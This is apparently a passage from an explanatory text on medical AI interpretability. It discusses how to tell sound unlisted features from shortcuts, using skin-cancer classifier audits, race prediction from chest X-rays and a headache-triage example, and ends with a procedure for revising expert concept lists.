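The finding depends on the network having detected causes of pain and not just the patient's race. If an X-ray reveals a patient's race, the network could narrow the gap by predicting more pain for Black patients. To rule this out, we should check that its score also predicts pain among patients of the same race. Unlike TAF, the score has no name or description. It indicates that the standard scale leaves something out, but a radiologist can't use it to work out what to look for in the next X-ray.

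### New, known elsewhere or unspoken

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question, even if it is familiar once someone points it out. A concept can therefore be missing from an expert list for different reasons, and these call for different responses.

| Kind of concept | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
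| New to everyone | Possibly some of AlphaZero's plans | Test it from scratch on new cases |
| Known elsewhere | Fragment length, already studied in cancer | Check whether the existing evidence applies here |
| Used by the experts but never stated | A physician's reaction to how frightened a patient sounds | Put it into words, then decide whether it belongs on the list |

The tumour-fat feature looked new when the network's developers found it, but after the comparison with SARIFA, it fits better in the second row. For the headache clinic, pain that worsens with exertion would also belong there, since emergency researchers have already linked it to causes inside the skull. AlphaZero's plans are harder to place, because players know the parts but don't seem to combine them the same way. The knee score can't go in any row until someone works out what the network responds to.

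A literature search or a conversation with colleagues in another speciality will often show that a concept is known elsewhere, but it won't uncover what experts do but never state. Asking them is not enough either, since the mathematics educators described earlier left some of their own rules out of their definitions even after months of work.

A better test is whether the concept already affects the experts' judgements. Pathologists who have never heard of TAF could look at pairs of slides from tumours of the same stage and grade, one with widespread TAF and one without, and say which patient is at greater risk. If they usually choose the slide with TAF, they were already using the feature or something close to it. If they choose at random but do better after a lesson on TAF, they have learned something new from the network.

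## How can a sound unlisted concept be told from a shortcut?

A pathologist can learn to recognise a feature without knowing whether it is a good reason for a prediction. Suppose the headache clinic finds two unlisted features in its triage model, pain that worsens with exertion and the nurse's abbreviation "pt". Probes detect both equally well, both predict emergencies in the clinic's records, and erasing either one lowers the urgency score by the same amount. No measurement inside the model can show which is the shortcut, because the difference lies in why each feature goes with emergencies. Exertional pain is linked to them through the patient's condition, and "pt" through which nurse took the call. Telling them apart requires evidence from patients, instruments and records.

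### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues made a detailed attempt to show experts a model's unlisted features. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two of them, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are smartphone apps. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm is an academic program whose later version gained approval in Europe. The fifth is modeled on the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

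For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to redraw a picture of a lesion twice, so that the classifier labelled one version benign and the other malignant. Training rewarded images that were realistic, close to the original and classified as requested. The researchers did this separately for dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying skin scope, and for ordinary clinical photographs. After removing pairs that had visible artefacts or didn't change the classification, they had 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical lesions left.

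Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which version was which or which classifier the images came from. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described every difference they saw. Each dermatologist used their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers then grouped these descriptions into a menu, which the dermatologists could still add to.

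| Difference | What it may mean | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Accepted sign of melanoma | Towards malignant, except in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| Atypical pigment network | Accepted sign of melanoma | Influenced DeepDerm and both apps on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Accepted sign of melanoma | Usually towards malignant |
| More textured background skin | Age, sun exposure or part of the body | Towards benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm |
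| Pinker background | Lighting or colour balance | Towards benign in some, malignant in others |
| Darker background skin | Shadow, camera settings or skin tone | Towards malignant |

The dermatologists named darker pigmentation in most pairs, more often than any other difference. Some other features, such as brown spots around a lesion, are hard to classify as sound or unsound. These spots can reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline uses them for diagnosis.

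The dermatologists and the classifiers, except ModelDerm, generally agreed on which image in a pair looked more malignant. ModelDerm agreed poorly with the dermatologists on clinical photographs, and its kappa on dermoscopic images was negative, meaning less agreement than chance. The dermoscopic result counts less against it because its developers had never trained it on such images. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were more accurate. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether a feature helps to identify the disease.

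### Naming concepts after seeing the model's behaviour

Unlike the headache physicians, the dermatologists named concepts after seeing how the model behaved, so they could report things that no guideline mentions. But they could name only differences they could see and describe, and the images that suggested a name could not also be used to test it independently.

Experts can also adjust an explanation once they know the result. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) showed generated image changes to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists. One classifier predicted poorly controlled blood sugar from photographs of the eye. A thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring at the edge of the cornea, lowered the predicted risk. This surprised the panel, because both the ring and high blood sugar become more common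 with age. The panel then suggested that the screening programme that supplied the photographs refers its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving healthier older people in the data. That may be right, but if the ring had raised the predicted risk, age would have explained the result just as easily.

Blinding kept the dermatologists from fitting their descriptions to a known answer. DeGrave and colleagues also tested one of those descriptions, pinkness, by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' notes. The dermatologists had noted pinkness most often for the competition-style classifier, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shifts changed DeepDerm's output most, by up to 0.17. How often experts notice a difference is therefore a poor guide to how strongly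 a classifier responds to it.

The image generator can also mislead experts. It may change a feature that accompanies melanoma in its own training data, and experts would then wrongly conclude that the classifier uses that feature. To check for this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary images, then added a red dot to every melanoma image used to train the generator. An older generator design altered the dot when it changed the classifier's prediction, although the classifier had no reason to use the dot. Their revised design did not alter it. However, the test covered only one artificial mark, and the revised generator still could not separate skin tone from lighting. It could also fail to reveal a feature the classifier uses if it draws that feature badly.

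In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that such methods explain one opaque model with another. Their alternative uses no generator. It starts with a healthy-looking image and finds the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased. It then identifies the pixels that were enough for that label and shifts part of the healthy-looking image towards their values until the classification changes. Every edit can be traced to the classifier's behaviour, but the edits need not resemble a real disease, so experts may struggle to name them.

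### Six tests and what they can miss

Once a feature has a name, researchers can test whether its link to the disease is real. Any such test can lead them to accept a shortcut or reject a sound feature.

| Test | How a shortcut can pass | How a sound feature can fail |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts at another site or with another instrument | Both sites share the practice that produces it | The new instrument records it poorly |
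| It still predicts after matching on the suspected confounder | The true confounder is something nobody recorded | The matching variable is an effect of the disease |
| It is specific to the condition | One clinic supplied most cases of that condition | It is a general sign of illness, such as fever |
| It has a plausible mechanism | Experts can explain almost anything | Nobody has worked out the biology |
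| It predicts outcomes and not only expert labels | It marks poor access to care, which worsens outcomes | Treatment prevented the outcome |
| Blinded experts can learn to see it | It is easy to see, like a ruler in the picture | It is too faint or too spread out for the eye |

Testing the model on data from another site is often the most revealing first step. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that had learned which hospital an X-ray came from, a cue that should be less useful at other hospitals. But this test can miss a shortcut that works at both sites. If both hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, for example, a model can still rely on signs that a portable machine took the X-ray.

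Matching and specificity would help interpret another of Lang and colleagues' findings. In a classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted risk. Eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel suspected confounding. Comparing women of the same age with and without eyeliner would test this. If eyeliner no longer predicted low haemoglobin, it would not belong on the list, though sex and age might.

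A proposed mechanism is weak evidence unless it makes a prediction that could turn out false. Lang and colleagues also studied a classifier that predicted whether a patient was Black from a chest X-ray, and found that a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability. The panel first considered bedside X-rays, which tend to show a higher collarbone. Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, so this explanation implied that a higher collarbone should raise the probability. A second explanation, based on bone density and curvature of the spine, also predicted the opposite of the observed effect. The panel then noted that White patients were relatively more common among the bedside images in this dataset, which fits the result but still needs to be tested.

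Outcomes matter because a model trained on experts' labels can learn the experts' habits. Microscopic examination of tissue had confirmed 13,072 of the 20,260 diagnoses in the dermoscopic data that DeGrave and colleagues used, while 1,207 rested on experts' consensus about a single image. A feature that predicted only the consensus diagnoses might reflect how dermatologists look at images. The knee-pain study avoided this problem by using the pain that patients reported, and the colon-cancer study avoided it by using patients' survival.

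A feature that people can learn to see, like the one in the colon-cancer study, is easier to check and discuss, but people can also learn to see shortcuts, such as eyeliner. How well the feature predicts outcomes for matched patients at another site should count for much more than whether people can learn to see it or whether there is a mechanism to explain it.

### Race in medical images

A feature can pass many of these tests and still be something a hospital should not use. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from collections not used in training. Radiologists do no better than chance, according to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

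Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Reducing the information from bone left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. The networks were predicting a social category, not a biological one, from a signal that the researchers could not isolate.

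Later work suggests that models predict race partly from how hospitals take and process the images. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether the signal lies in the grey levels instead of the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that a count of grey levels was enough to predict race, and that the patient's position relative to the machine also contributes. The automated system in *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also attributed the signal to image acquisition, but its top answer was right only 47% of the time on a benchmark with known answers. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex worked at other institutions,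 but predictions of race did not transfer well.

How the X-rays were taken may not be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race using X-rays from a single hospital or a single type of equipment.

A diagnostic model doesn't necessarily use race just because race can be read from an image. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed what a linear probe could read about an attribute and retrained the diagnostic classifier. Race was readable with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which was harder to read (0.774), lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018. A nonlinear network could still read race after the removal with an AUC of 0.91, so the experiment rules out heavy linear use but provides less evidence about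 other kinds.

Even so, patients can face unequal errors. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. They found no significant difference in AUC between race groups. But false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, they differed significantly in 54 models, by a median of 6 per 100.

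For example, suppose a model gives two healthy patients in one group scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and two ill patients scores of 0.6 and 0.8. In another group, every score is 0.15 higher. The model ranks all the ill patients above the healthy ones within each group, so its AUC is 1 in both. But a shared threshold of 0.5 produces no false alarms in the first group and one in the second, where a healthy patient scores 0.55.

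Kim and colleagues report an average AUC gap of 0.069 between race groups, which seems to conflict with Lotfinia and colleagues' result. Chance may explain part of the conflict. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the best and worst of several groups will differ somewhat in any finite sample, even if the model works equally well for all of them.

Separate thresholds for each racial group could even out the false alarms, but the hospital would then have to use each patient's recorded race. Whoever writes a rule against using race as a reason for a diagnosis therefore needs to state whether it also forbids using race to correct for unequal errors.

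Forbidding a concept also takes more than deleting its name. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs, the AUC for predicting race from a diagnostic model fell from 0.623 to 0.593 at an outside hospital but did not fall at the original hospital. The rule should therefore require the model's output to stay the same when only the forbidden attribute changes.

Testing that directly requires generated images. The method in *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) caught 96.1% of biased models in artificial tests but flagged 22.0% of fair ones. If one model in ten were biased, about two-thirds of the models it flagged would be fair, so a flag is a reason to investigate a model but is not enough to condemn it.

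### A procedure for revising the list

Lang and colleagues' panel is a useful starting point. Its clinicians said what each image change showed, the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier, and the result was a set of hypotheses for further research. A clinic that wants to change its list has to go on to a decision:

1. People who did not discover the feature describe it without knowing which way it moves the prediction. They write a definition that others can apply.
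2. The panel writes down its preferred explanation and at least one rival. Someone who knows how the data were collected, such as a nurse or technician, should help with the rival.
3. For each explanation, the panel states what new data should show, including the direction of the effect, before anyone looks.
4. Analysts test the predictions on patients who played no part in the discovery, and record the failures as well as the successes.
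5. Clinicians and statisticians decide whether the feature is sound. A group that includes patients and someone responsible for legal and ethical questions decides whether the model may use it.

The panel should add a concept if it predicts outcomes at a second site and still does so after cases are matched on the rival explanations. It should split a concept if only part of it passes these tests, as might happen with sex, age and eyeliner. A concept that predicts well but fails the group's review stays on the list marked "forbidden". All other concepts remain pending. Each entry should include the concept's definition, the size and direction of its effect, the data used, the failed tests, any dissent and a review date.

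A convincing story should carry little weight in these decisions. Suppose experts can find a plausible mechanism for 90% of sound features and 80% of shortcuts. Then

odds that the feature is sound, after the story = odds before × (0.9 / 0.8)

If a feature is equally likely to be sound or a shortcut, an expert's explanation raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 53%. Passing a test would raise it to 80% if 80% of sound features and 20% of shortcuts pass. The panel can estimate its own figures by having its experts explain a mix of real findings and findings whose direction has been secretly reversed. If the experts explain both equally well, their explanations are not evidence that a feature is sound.

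### Messages sent at night

Suppose the headache clinic finds that its model raises its urgency rating for messages sent between midnight and six. A physician suggests that raised pressure in the skull can wake patients, so those who write at night are sicker. A nurse points out that the clinic's website accepts only urgent messages at night, so patients with mild headaches wait until morning.

The panel writes down where the predictions of these explanations differ. If the physician is right, headaches that wake patients should have more serious causes, whatever time the patients write. If the nurse is right, the hour a message is sent should not predict how serious the cause is at a partner clinic whose website accepts all messages around the clock.

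At the partner clinic, doctors follow patients for three months and find a serious cause in 4% of both those who wrote at night and those who wrote by day. Among 100 patients who said the headache woke them, nine have a serious cause. The panel therefore splits the feature in two. It records the hour as a shortcut, and the developers retrain the model without timestamps. It adds "woken by the headache" to the list as pending, with a definition that excludes people who were already awake. Nine cases in 100 could reflect a true rate from about 4% to 16%, so the panel asks for more patients before it lets the concept count towards urgency.
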